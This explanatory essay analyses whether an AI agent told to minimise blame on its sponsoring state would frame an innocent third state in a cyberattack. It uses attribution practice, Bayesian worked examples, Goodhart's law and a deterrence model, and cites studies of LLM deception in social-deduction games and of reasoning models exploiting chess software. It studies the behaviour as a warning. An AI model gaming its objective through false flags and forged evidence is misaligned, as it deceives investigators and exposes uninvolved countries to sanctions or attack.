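# Why an AI agent told to keep blame off its sponsor may frame a third state

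## How defenders assign blame for a cyber operation

A cyber operation is an intrusion into someone else's computers to steal information or to disrupt or destroy the machines. States run these operations against one another and seldom admit it, so a state that discovers an intrusion usually has to work out for itself who was behind it, a process specialists call attribution. Almost any response, from a diplomatic protest to a counterattack, depends on identifying the attacker.

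The attacking state would like to keep the victim from identifying it, and it may give that job to an AI agent, which is software that makes and carries out plans toward a goal with little step-by-step direction. Suppose the state tells the agent to run an operation and minimize the chance that the victim blames the state. The agent might go beyond the stealth this instruction seems to request and incriminate a country that had nothing to do with the attack. Whether it would do so depends partly on how victims decide whom to blame.

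### What investigators work from

American government investigators start by studying the intrusion's techniques and malware, then look for the servers that controlled the malware, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. They also analyze why anyone would target that victim, and draw on published work from security firms, think tanks and the press.

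The question "who did it?" can refer to the machine an attack came from, the person at the keyboard or the party ultimately responsible, a distinction Lin draws in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*. In his imaginary case, a man named George, working from Greece, attacks a Defense Department computer in San Francisco through the hijacked computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group whose head is a close friend of a senior operative in the FSB, Russia's security service. Investigators may be able to use network records to trace the attack from San Francisco to Arkansas to Greece, but nothing on those machines settles whether George, the gang, Russia or China should answer for it. Ultimate responsibility is the hardest of the three to establish from technical traces, and it is the one that matters to a state that wants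 to avoid blame.

Code is often the most distinctive trace. Programmers reuse their own work, so shared code can link different programs to the same makers. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) gives the example of Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Analysts were reasonably certain that its makers also wrote a later program called Duqu, because the two shared key modules that were not widely available. Other tools are so common among intruders that finding one hardly narrows the list of suspects.

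Attackers also reuse servers and domain names, because new ones take time and money to set up. They work office hours too. When American prosecutors indicted five officers of China's People's Liberation Army in 2014, they noted that the group's control systems were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and on weekends, Shanghai time. A keyboard setting or slang in a file name can hint at a native language. Rid and Buchanan consider working hours and language easy to fake, but investigators still use them to check conclusions reached by other means.

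Governments can draw on secret intelligence as well. In 1998 American officials discovered that foreign spies had been copying files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities, a case known as Moonlight Maze. Military intelligence staff began with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked overhead imagery of suspect buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. They needed this wider material to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Private firms usually have no access to such sources, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and have generally named a group of hackers rather than a government. An attacker who wipes the logs on a hacked server still cannot remove most of this evidence, such as a conversation that a foreign service has already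 recorded.

A defender can weigh motive before anyone has opened a log file. Lin suggests asking who would benefit from the intrusion and which countries are in a dispute with the victim, and adds that a friendly state is a less likely culprit than a hostile one. These considerations produce the defender's prior suspicion, a term used here for the probability the defender gives each suspect before looking at forensic evidence.

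In a real investigation, analysts combine several kinds of evidence. In 2020 the security firm FireEye discovered that intruders had entered American agencies and corporations by hiding malware in updates to a widely used network-management program from SolarWinds. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (Rani, Saha and Shukla, 2024) retraces how analysts attributed the intrusion to APT29, a group backed by the Russian state. The code resembled the group's earlier work, and the choice of victims suited its aims. The methods also fitted its past behavior, since the intruders generated their control domains by algorithm and used legitimate passwords to stay inside networks for months.

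### Why the verdict is a probability

None of these clues is proof by itself. Lin compares them to weak radars. If several independent radars each show a doubtful target at the same spot, it is very unlikely that all of them are wrong. The comparison holds only if the clues are independent, so five clues that all come from one borrowed toolkit are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

Software can also leave defenders in doubt. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) examines a destructive attack on Ukrainian government systems in January 2022. American prosecutors later charged members of Unit 29155 of Russian military intelligence over the attack. The researchers gave its technical traces to eight standard classifiers, programs that sort new cases by their resemblance to old ones. Five matched the attack to a different unit of the same service, three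 of them with roughly 90 percent confidence or more. The other three matched it to Unit 29155, one with 92 percent confidence. Either result would have led a defender to blame the right country, but the researchers had trained the programs only on groups they classed as Russian, so the test could hardly have pointed to another country.

In *ARCANE*, Weinberg (2026) simulated eight state hacking groups from four countries and summarized each campaign in 24 numbers, covering such things as timing, tools and the use of anonymizing networks. On a scale where 1 means identical, two campaigns by the same group scored 0.85 on average and two by different groups scored 0.80. With so little difference between groups, his method identified the right one 31 percent of the time and a simpler method 43 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. These are not the success rates of real agencies,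 because the groups were synthetic and the method had no information from spies or intercepts. But the results show that working habits can be weak evidence when skilled attackers have similar ones.

When governments name the actor behind a cyber operation, they say how confident they are. The Congressional Research Service describes three levels used in the United States. High confidence means that the attribution is beyond a reasonable doubt and there is no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives are possible. Low confidence means that the evidence points to one actor but significant gaps remain.

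A victim may believe that a state attacked it and still not blame that state publicly. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, the Syrians at first did not even acknowledge the attack. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models the decision as a game. The victim gains *g* by blaming an attacker that is vulnerable to blame, loses *C* by blaming one that is not, and loses *n* by staying silent. It should assign blame when it puts the probability that the attacker is vulnerable above (*C* − *n*)/(*g* + *C*). Public anger at inaction raises *n*, which lowers this threshold. The formula concerns the attacker's vulnerability, not its identity, but a similar calculation plausibly applies to identity, in which case the amount of suspicion needed for an accusation would depend on what the victim could lose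 by accusing and by keeping quiet.

### Hiding and impersonating

An attacker who wants to avoid attribution can mask its identity or appear as someone else. American University's *The Evolution of Cyber Attribution* lists both options. Either can keep the defender from naming the real culprit, but appearing as someone else also casts suspicion on a third party, much as a burglar might by leaving a neighbor's glove at the scene.

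From here on, a clean operation means one that removes the attacker's traces and plants no evidence. Framing means planting evidence so that the defender blames an innocent party, and an operation that does this is called a false flag. States have attempted false flags, with mixed results.

### One attack, three suspects

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument. The sponsor (S) is the state for which the agent carries out the operation. The defender is the victim state and the investigators who decide whom to blame. A third state (T) took no part but could plausibly be suspected. The others (O) are all the remaining suspects, who are also innocent.

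After the attack but before any forensic work, the defender's prior suspicion is 0.50 for S, 0.30 for T and 0.20 for O, perhaps because S has the bitterest quarrel with the victim and T a milder one. These add up to 1 because the defender is sure that exactly one of the suspects did it. Estimates can easily fail to add up to 1 when people or programs assess each suspect separately. When Adamov and Carlsson asked ChatGPT for the five most probable culprits behind WhisperGate, it returned likelihoods of 80, 70, 65, 60 and 55 percent, which add up to 330 percent.

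Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise such probabilities when evidence arrives, and Weinberg writes it out for any number of suspects. For the sponsor, with *e* standing for the evidence, it reads:

P(S | *e*) = P(*e* | S) × P(S) / [P(*e* | S) × P(S) + P(*e* | T) × P(T) + P(*e* | O) × P(O)]

The defender multiplies each suspect's prior by the probability of finding this evidence if that suspect did it, then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the results add up to 1. Only the proportions between the probabilities of the evidence affect the result, not their absolute sizes. If the evidence is eight times as probable under one suspect as under another, the likelihood ratio between them is 8, whether the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.05 or 0.08 and 0.01.

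Suppose the agent runs an open operation, meaning one that leaves the sponsor's own traces in place. The defender finds code and servers that are eight times as likely to appear if S is responsible as they are if T or O is.

| Suspect | Prior suspicion | Relative probability of the traces | Product | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.50 | 8 | 4.00 | 0.89 |
| T | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
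| O | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 4.50 | 1.00 |

The sponsor's probability is 4.00 divided by 4.50, or 0.89. Odds give the same result, since S started at even odds against everyone else combined, and a likelihood ratio of 8 turns 1 to 1 into 8 to 1. Three independent clues, each twice as probable if S did it, would also give a ratio of 8 (2 × 2 × 2). No evidence in this calculation has cleared T or O. Their probabilities fell only because the sponsor's rose, and T is still 1.5 times as likely as O to be responsible.

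In a clean operation, the agent removes those traces. The defender finds no evidence that is more likely under one suspect than another, so they multiply every prior by the same number. Dividing by the total then gives the original probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

That result assumes, for simplicity, that the defender learns nothing from missing evidence, though real investigators often do. Rid and Buchanan observe that how an intruder covers its tracks can reveal its intentions, fear of reprisal and sophistication, and that some of the harder techniques, such as altering the timestamps in log files, are much less common than others. If a clean operation were twice as probable from S as from T or O, the same arithmetic would raise the sponsor's probability from 0.50 to 0.67. The example omits this effect to keep the result of a clean operation fixed and simple.

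Rid and Buchanan would object to the formula itself as well as to the simplification. They hold that no technical routine can calculate attribution, and they warn that mathematical formalism in this field can suggest a precision nobody has. This is a good reason not to apply the formula to real evidence and treat the result as precise. The example assumes only that suspicion rises for the suspect whose guilt would make the evidence more probable and falls for the rest. A competent investigator reasons the same way without using numbers.

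### What the agent is told to minimize

The sponsor, S, wants a successful operation, no retaliation, no wider war, and no damage to its relations with countries it has no quarrel with. These goals are hard to specify in full, so S has the agent compare plans using a proxy objective, a measurable quantity to optimize in place of what its principal (the party the agent acts for) wants. Here the proxy is the probability the defender ends up assigning to S being responsible. This seems sensible, since a state that nobody suspects is unlikely to suffer reprisals.

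Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, under which, as it is usually worded, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. For example, the share of cases a police force closes may track good detective work reasonably well as long as nobody's career depends on it. Once promotions depend on it, officers can raise the figure by doing worse work, such as charging whoever is easiest to convict. A proxy matches the real aim within the range of behavior people had in mind when they chose it, and someone trying only to raise the number may go outside that range.

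An agent instructed only to optimize the sponsor's proxy would do best by doing nothing, because without an operation there is no victim and no blame. The sponsor therefore also requires the agent to complete the mission, and the agent ranks only plans that do so. Of the two plans so far, the agent prefers the clean operation, which leaves the sponsor's share of suspicion at 0.50, to the open one, which leaves it at 0.89. Deleting traces cannot reduce the remaining 0.50, because the defender held that suspicion before examining any machines.

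## The case that minimizing the sponsor's blame leads to framing

An agent that ranks plans only by the sponsor's share of suspicion has a reason to keep looking for one that beats the clean operation's 0.50. The argument that its search ends in framing has six premises:

1. Among plans that complete the mission, the agent prefers whichever leaves the defender giving S the lowest probability.
2. The suspects' probabilities add up to 1, so the sponsor's can fall only if someone else's rises.
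3. Removing traces cannot push S below the prior of 0.50.
4. Evidence planted against an innocent party looks more probable to the defender if that party is guilty than if S is. It therefore can push S below 0.50.
5. The agent is able to plant such evidence, and the risk of exposure is too small to cancel the gain.
6. No other term in the objective counts against the plan.

If all of this is true, the plan that scores best frames somebody. The sponsor's instruction determines how the agent ranks plans and what it leaves out, and much of the rest of the argument follows from the rules of probability. The argument is most open to challenge on the factual question of whether an agent can forge evidence that survives an investigation.

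### What framing does to the numbers

Suppose the agent removes the sponsor's traces, as in a clean operation, and then plants evidence that the defender considers ten times as probable if T did it as if S or O did. Multiplying the prior probabilities by these relative likelihoods gives 0.50 for S, 3.00 for T (0.30 × 10) and 0.20 for O, a total of 3.70. The defender's probability that S did it is then 0.50 / 3.70, or 0.135. If the agent plants equally convincing evidence against O instead, that probability is 0.18.

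| Plan | Suspicion of S | Suspicion of T | Suspicion of O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open operation | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Clean operation | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Framing O | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Framing T | 0.135 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

T is the better party to frame because the defender already half suspects it. More generally, planted evidence with a likelihood ratio of *r* against an innocent party whose prior is *p* takes a sponsor whose prior is *s* to

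*s* / (1 + (*r* − 1) × *p*)

and this gets smaller as *p* grows. O is also a group, while a planted trail usually has to lead to someone in particular. If O consists of four states with a prior of 0.05 each, framing one of them leaves S at 0.34. The agent does best with the innocent party that the defender suspects most, for the same reason that a thief with a stolen watch to plant would choose the neighbor with a criminal record.

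Removing the sponsor's traces still matters. If the agent planted evidence against T but left those traces in place, S would end up at 0.56, which is worse than a clean operation with no forgery.

The agent could also get S below 0.50 by fabricating an alibi, meaning evidence that S in particular was not involved. If the defender considered that evidence one tenth as likely under S's guilt as under anyone else's, S would fall to 0.09, while T would rise to 0.55 and O to 0.36. That is a better result for S than either framing plan gives, but an alibi is probably harder to fabricate, since it would have to cover all of a state's agencies and any outsiders it could hire. A false trail to T only has to implicate T convincingly. Either method increases the total suspicion on the innocent suspects, because any suspicion removed from S shifts to them.

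### How much risk of exposure the agent would accept

Forged evidence can backfire if the defender discovers that it is fake. The defender will then wonder who forged it, and T is unlikely to have forged evidence against itself. Ruling out T is enough to raise the probability of S's guilt from 0.50 to 0.71 (0.50 divided by 0.70). If the defender also thinks S is somewhat more likely than O to forge evidence, that probability might reach 0.80, a figure invented like the others in the example.

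Let *x* be the probability that the defender exposes the forgery. Framing T then leaves S at 0.80 with probability *x* and at 0.135 with probability 1 − *x*, while a clean operation leaves S at 0.50 for certain. An agent that minimizes the average prefers framing when

0.80*x* + 0.135(1 − *x*) < 0.50

Subtracting 0.135 from both sides gives 0.665*x* < 0.365, so *x* must be below about 0.55. The agent would frame T even if it expected the defender to catch the forgery slightly more than half the time. With a 20 percent risk of exposure, the sponsor's average suspicion would be 0.27, a little over half the level after a clean operation.

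The threshold depends on how good the forgery is and how much its exposure would increase the defender's suspicion of S. If exposure made the defender certain that S did it, the threshold would fall to 42 percent. A weak forgery, only twice as probable if T did it as if S did, leaves the defender's probability that S did it at 0.38 when it works, so it is worth trying only if the risk of exposure is below 28 percent. Even a forgery that reduced this probability to zero would do worse than a clean operation if the risk of exposure were above 62.5 percent, which is 0.50 divided by 0.80.

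In all of these figures, each point of suspicion counts as equally bad. But a sponsor might care only about whether the defender accuses it. In the model by Edwards and colleagues, the defender makes an accusation once its confidence passes some cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.60, a clean operation never leads to an accusation and framing leads to one whenever the defender exposes it, so an agent minimizing the chance of an accusation has no reason to frame anyone. With a cutoff of 0.40, a clean operation always leads to an accusation, so framing is better unless exposure is certain. The incentive to frame is therefore strongest when the sponsor is already a leading suspect and the defender is willing to act on modest confidence.

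### Why the harm to T does not restrain the agent

Framing T raises suspicion of it from 0.30 to 0.81, which could lead to sanctions or an attack on a country that did nothing. The sponsor may well mind this, but the agent ranks plans by a score that doesn't separately count harm to T.

Because the probabilities add up to 1, the sponsor's probability equals 1 minus the combined probability of T and O. Minimizing the sponsor's probability is therefore the same as maximizing that combined probability. A sponsor might hesitate to order an agent to make innocent countries look as guilty as possible, but the agent would rank every plan identically under that order and the original instruction.

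The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an informal warning about the general danger in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, he wrote, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values," and the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about a set of attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that covers only some of them. Increasing any attribute makes the person better off, and increasing any attribute in the objective raises the robot's score. A constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible, and increasing any attribute uses up some of the available room. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

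Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed room to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimizing.

That outcome may not be bad if the floors are comfortable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is bad. For any level of utility, however low, full optimization eventually takes the person to that level or below it if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every such incomplete objective exactly when, loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The condition is met, for example, when each attribute contributes separately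 to utility and to the constraint, and further gains in any attribute become worth less and less relative to how much of the constraint they use up.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the objective includes only the first two. Overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, and this happens whichever two attributes the designers choose. The blame example follows a similar pattern. Moving from an open operation to a clean one improves the score and benefits the sponsor. Moving on to framing improves the score again but damages something else the sponsor wants.

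The theorems do not apply exactly to the example. T and O cannot both reach their worst possible position, because they cannot each have a probability of 1, and the harm to them is limited, whereas the second theorem requires that it can be as large as necessary. But the step in the first proof still applies: as long as the agent can lower suspicion of S by raising suspicion of T, it has not found its best plan. Here the limited room is the requirement that suspicion add up to 1. The second theorem also points to a gap in the argument, since framing is a failure for the sponsor only if the sponsor cares enough about what happens to T. A sponsor that did not care would get what it wanted, and only others would be harmed.

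*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts Russell's suggestion that omitted variables readily go to extremes when an agent is pushing some quantity to an unusual value. It finds this less obvious for ordinary targets. An AI told to build as many widgets as possible gains from controlling the world's industry, while one told to build 15 might simply build them. By the same reasoning, an agent told to keep suspicion of S at or below 0.50 could carry out a clean operation and go no further. The post argues that ordinary targets are risky too, because if random events can move production away from 15, an agent penalized for every deviation benefits from controlling whatever might cause one. An agent required to hold suspicion steady could likewise benefit from controlling what investigators find.

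Another post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, objects that extreme settings are attractive only to an agent that knows its environment perfectly. An agent with imperfect knowledge would avoid drastic steps it could not reverse. One commenter replied that this shows how a careful agent might be possible, but not that careless ones are unlikely. In the blame example, the agent is uncertain whether the defender will expose the forgery, and the 55 percent threshold already accounts for that. Caution could make the agent estimate the risk more pessimistically or demand a margin of safety before framing anyone. But the agent would be cautious only about the sponsor's score, so its caution would not protect T if it became confident that nobody would detect the forgery.

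### Which kind of Goodhart failure this is

Goodhart's law covers several different ways for a proxy to fail. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four, building on a taxonomy that Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrated with basketball:

- Regressional failure comes from noise. Height goes with skill at basketball, but imperfectly, so a random seven-footer is probably not as good as the best player, who may be several inches shorter.
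- Extremal failure happens when a proxy reaches values at which its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. The tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal failure happens when someone acts on the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Practicing basketball will not make anyone taller.
- Adversarial failure involves another party with its own aims, such as a hopeful player who lies about his height.

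Framing is mainly an extremal failure. Among the plans a sponsor is likely to have in mind, those with low blame are quiet ones, in which the agent takes only what it came for, leaves few traces and gives nobody else a reason to get involved. Among these plans, blame is a good guide to what the sponsor wants. But the plans with the very least blame frame a third state, which adds a second hostile act against a second country. *Embedded Agency* (2019) draws the same general distinction between typical outputs, which avoid this failure, and the results of optimizing too hard.

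Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of extremal failure a change in regime, where the proxy relates to the goal one way up to some boundary and another way beyond it. In the example, the boundary is the defender's prior probability that the sponsor is guilty, which is 0.50. The agent can bring the defender's suspicion of the sponsor down to that level by hiding. To lower it further, the agent needs the defender to suspect somebody else more than before, and apart from luck that means misleading the defender about who is guilty.

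There is also a causal element, because planting evidence changes the defender's verdict without making the sponsor's conduct any quieter. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of manipulation to a teacher altering test scores, which does not improve learning. They also describe a "cobra effect," in which the person setting the incentive treats some factor as fixed and the agent changes that factor to improve the measure. The name comes from a story in which the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The sponsor who wrote the instruction probably assumed that any evidence against T would be genuine.

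Garrabrant's test for causal failure is whether the problem disappears when one merely selects cases in which the proxy is already high, without acting to raise it. Suppose the sponsor searched a large collection of past operations for the one whose real author the victim suspected least. A successful false flag could easily rank first. The problem would remain, so the extremal label fits better. The label matters in practice because Garrabrant recommends different responses. For purely regressional failure, he advises continuing to choose the option with the highest score. For extremal failure, he recommends a high score that is not so high as to leave familiar territory.

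El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study mathematically how bad things get as optimization of a measure becomes stronger. They treat the measure as the goal plus a gap, and prove that the answer depends on how often very large gaps occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier assumption that the gap is independent of the goal and add a benign case, in which the measure stops being informative but the goal keeps improving. This happens when the goal and the gap both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the gap.

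Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example of the strong law, in which very large gaps are much more common than very large values of the goal and tend to come with low values of the goal. As selection pushes scores higher, the gap comes to account for nearly all of the score, and the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum. Framing resembles this example more than the bell curves. Past the boundary, the agent can improve its score only by moving suspicion onto innocent countries, so the plans that score best tend to harm those countries most.

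In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use these results to argue for a limit on how strongly developers optimize general-purpose AI. They consider the strong law a plausible default for such systems, because the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal, and a developer who had one would not need a proxy.

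Their argument is about training AI models, so applying it to an agent's choice among plans is an extension. The theorems behind it cover particular families of probability distributions, and they do not establish that the strong law is a plausible default, which is a judgment. The point about the breaking point still applies to the sponsor. The breaking point in the example is easy to find, at 0.50, only because the example states the defender's prior. A real sponsor does not know exactly how much its victim suspected it beforehand. If the agent reports that a plan will leave suspicion at 0.135, the sponsor cannot tell from that number whether the agent would be hiding its tracks from a defender who barely suspected S, or forging evidence against T.

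### The conditions the argument needs

The argument requires the defender to start with a substantial prior for the sponsor. A state that the defender barely suspects has little to gain by framing another and could draw attention to itself by trying. Suppose the defender's prior for S is only 0.05, with the rest divided between T and O in the same proportion as before. A clean operation leaves S at 0.05, and framing T with the same evidence lowers it to about 0.01, a gain of 0.04 compared with 0.365 in the main example. If an exposed forgery shifts suspicion in the same way as before, it raises S to 0.17, and the highest acceptable risk of exposure falls from 55 percent to 25 percent.

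The agent must also be able to forge convincing evidence. It has to know what the defender associates with T and reproduce it well enough that the defender thinks it is much more likely to have come from T than from anyone else. The likelihood ratio of 10 in the example is an assumption about the agent's skill.

Forging the trail skillfully is not enough if the defender expects framing, because the ratio measures how the defender reads the evidence. If the defender considers a trail to T just as likely to be the work of S as of T, the ratio is 1 and S stays at 0.50. If the defender considers it more likely to be the work of S, framing is worse for S than a clean operation, even when nobody can prove the forgery.

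The party game Werewolf, in which a hidden team of wolves tries to keep the villagers from identifying them, offers a small-scale analogy. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models play 200 games and collected 1,224 messages in which one player cast suspicion on another. They showed these messages to 40 model configurations in the position of a villager and asked how each message changed their view of both players, on a scale from −3 (toward villager) to +3 (toward wolf). When a wolf made a direct accusation, suspicion of the accused rose by 0.74 on average and suspicion of the wolf fell by 0.34. The models rated the two players separately, so raising one rating did not automatically lower the other.

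Prior distrust made a large difference. When models with at least 30 billion parameters already strongly suspected the wolf, its accusations lowered their suspicion of the accused by 0.12 and raised their suspicion of the wolf by 0.47. An accusation in a game is much weaker than forged technical evidence, and the experiment did not include the leading closed models or any human investigators. But it does show that an accusation can shift suspicion to an innocent party in some cases and increase suspicion of the guilty one in others.

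Finally, the agent has to search widely enough to consider framing. If it considers only ways of hiding, it will choose the clean operation. A similar incentive has not always led language models to blame others. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which impostors try to eliminate the other players without being caught. Every player was a copy of Llama 3.2, a 2024 model. The impostors mostly gave vague or hedged answers and seldom told outright lies. They became more deceptive under social pressure, but this did not reliably help them win.

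Agents that train on the game itself may find more aggressive strategies. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a sample game in which the impostor persuades a crewmate to vote out an innocent player, though one transcript does not show how often this happens. Maier and colleagues mention a closer parallel from chess, where reasoning models told to beat a strong program often exploited flaws in the game's software once they judged that they could not win by legal moves. An agent that has removed every trace and still faces a suspicion of 0.50 is in a similar position, because more hiding will not improve its score. A more capable agent is more likely to find the remaining options and carry them out well. This is consistent with the view in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026)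 that the danger in a fixed, outcome-based objective comes from an agent's competence.

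## The case that alert investigators make framing pointless

A defender who knows that sponsors plant evidence will discount a trail that leads to T, and the more often S plants such trails, the less they will count against T. If investigators adjust this way, the agent may gain nothing from framing T, even if its forgeries are flawless.

### Attackers who hide behind one another

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who reasons like this. The defender faces several potential attackers. At most one gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, which represents everything it can learn about the incident, such as the systems targeted, the server locations and the coding style. One possible signal is that nothing unusual has happened. The others point to an attacker with varying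 reliability.

The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It can miss an attack, as Iran did when it blamed faulty parts and poor engineering for the damage from Stuxnet. It can see an attack where there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch. It can also blame the wrong party. In 1998 the Pentagon at first attributed a series of intrusions to Iraq, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

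An attacker gains *x* from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains *y*, which is less than 1, from retaliating against the guilty party and loses 1 − *y* from retaliating against an innocent one. It therefore retaliates only when it thinks the probability that a suspect is guilty is above 1 − *y*. If *y* is one quarter, the defender has to be more than 75 percent sure. An attacker goes ahead if *x* is larger than the amount by which attacking raises its risk of retaliation.

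The defender works out these probabilities with Bayes' rule, and each attacker's prior depends on how often the defender expects it to attack. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any sign of an attack and suspects the rest less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues compare suspicion to a fixed resource, where one attacker drawing more leaves less for the others. The suspects' probabilities in the blame example add up to 1 because of the same property.

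### Whom a mimic imitates

In an extension of the model, one attacker, the mimic, can make its attacks resemble those of others. It chooses how often to attack and how often to imitate each of the other attackers. Imitation can fail, in which case the signal is equally likely to point to any of the remaining attackers, including the mimic.

The mimic chooses its mix of victims to minimize its chance of suffering retaliation. For each possible signal, it multiplies the probability that its attack produces that signal by the probability that the defender responds by retaliating against the mimic, and adds up the results. S's agent has nearly the same problem, with suspicion in place of retaliation.

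The defender's response depends on how often it expects the mimic to imitate each state. In the model's equilibrium, the defender's expectations are correct and nobody could do better by changing only their own behavior. If the mimic imitated one state too often, the defender would start to treat that state's marks as a sign of the mimic, and the mimic would do better by imitating another state. It stops shifting when all the states it imitates give it equally good cover, allowing for how well it can imitate each.

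Under the paper's sixth proposition, other things being equal, the mimic imitates a state more often if that state is more aggressive, easier to identify, easier to detect or easier to imitate. Aggressive states are useful to imitate because the defender readily believes that they attacked. The mimic also benefits from imitating a state that is easy to detect and identify, because that state's own attacks usually produce signals that clearly point to it. The defender therefore takes those signals as strong evidence against that state and suspects the mimic less.

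As examples, Baliga and colleagues cite Russia's use of North Korean IP addresses in its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics and Russian hackers' use of Iranian tools in the Middle East. North Korea and Iran already had reputations for aggression online. These cases fit the proposition but do not test it, which would require counting which states attackers imitate and which they do not.

The proposition also assumes that only one attacker can imitate others. Baliga and colleagues assume this because several mimics would have a motive to coordinate, and the model would then have several equilibria, each with a different state as the favorite victim. If many states gave their agents the same instruction that S gave, the model would not predict which country the agents would frame.

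### The example with a defender who expects framing

In the first version of the example, the planted evidence was ten times as probable if T attacked as if S did, however often S framed people. A second version, again with invented numbers, lets the defender take S's habits into account. The priors are still 0.50 for S, 0.30 for T and 0.20 for O. T's own attacks always leave T's marks, and O's attacks never leave any. S always removes its own traces and can then plant perfect copies of T's marks or leave nothing.

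Suppose the defender believes that S never frames anyone. If the defender finds T's marks, it concludes that T is guilty, and suspicion of S falls to zero. If it finds no marks, it rules T out, and suspicion of S rises to 0.71 (0.50 divided by 0.70). S would therefore do better to start framing T.

Now suppose that S frames T every time and the defender knows it. T's marks could come from S or T but not from O, so the probability that S is responsible is 0.50 divided by 0.80, or 0.625. This is higher than S's prior of 0.50 because the marks rule out O, and part of the suspicion of O shifts to S. An attack without marks would now point to O alone, so S would do better to go back to clean operations, but only until the defender learned of that habit too.

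If S frames T in a fraction *f* of its attacks, and the defender knows *f*, suspicion of S after T's marks appear is

0.50*f* / (0.50*f* + 0.30)

and after an attack with no marks it is

0.50(1 − *f*) / (0.50(1 − *f*) + 0.20)

The two are equal when *f* is 0.60, and both are then exactly 0.50. S then has no reason to prefer either kind of attack, and the defender's expectation is correct, so this is the equilibrium.

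| How often S frames T | Suspicion of S if T's marks appear | Suspicion of S if no marks appear | Average over S's own attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 30 percent | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 60 percent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always | 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 |

In this version, running a clean operation means imitating O, whose attacks also leave no marks. S divides its attacks between T's style and O's in the ratio 0.30 to 0.20, which is also the ratio of their priors, so the defender learns nothing about S from either style. T has the higher prior and S imitates it more often, which is consistent with the sixth proposition.

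### Why framing cannot lower suspicion on average

No entry in the table's last column is below 0.50, and no cleverer strategy could produce one. If the defender knows how S behaves, then their average suspicion of S, taken over the attacks S carries out, cannot be lower than the defender's prior suspicion. This follows from a general result about Bayes' rule, which Francetich and Kreps (2014) state in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*: the expected probability of the true state of affairs is never below its prior.

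The proof is short. Let *p* be the prior for S, let P(*e*) be the overall probability the defender gives to finding evidence *e*, and let Q(*e*) be its suspicion of S after finding it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an attack by S produces *e* is Q(*e*) × P(*e*) / *p*. To get the average suspicion when S is guilty, multiply this by Q(*e*) and add up over all possible evidence:

average suspicion = [sum of P(*e*) × Q(*e*)²] / *p*

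*The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026), which is about recovering equations from data, uses the same identity. The sum in brackets is the average of *Q*². The average of *Q* is *p*, because the defender's probabilities after seeing the evidence must average to its starting probability. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the sum is at least *p*², and dividing by *p* leaves at least *p*. The result is exactly *p* only if the defender suspects S equally whatever the evidence, which S achieves by framing T 60 percent of the time.

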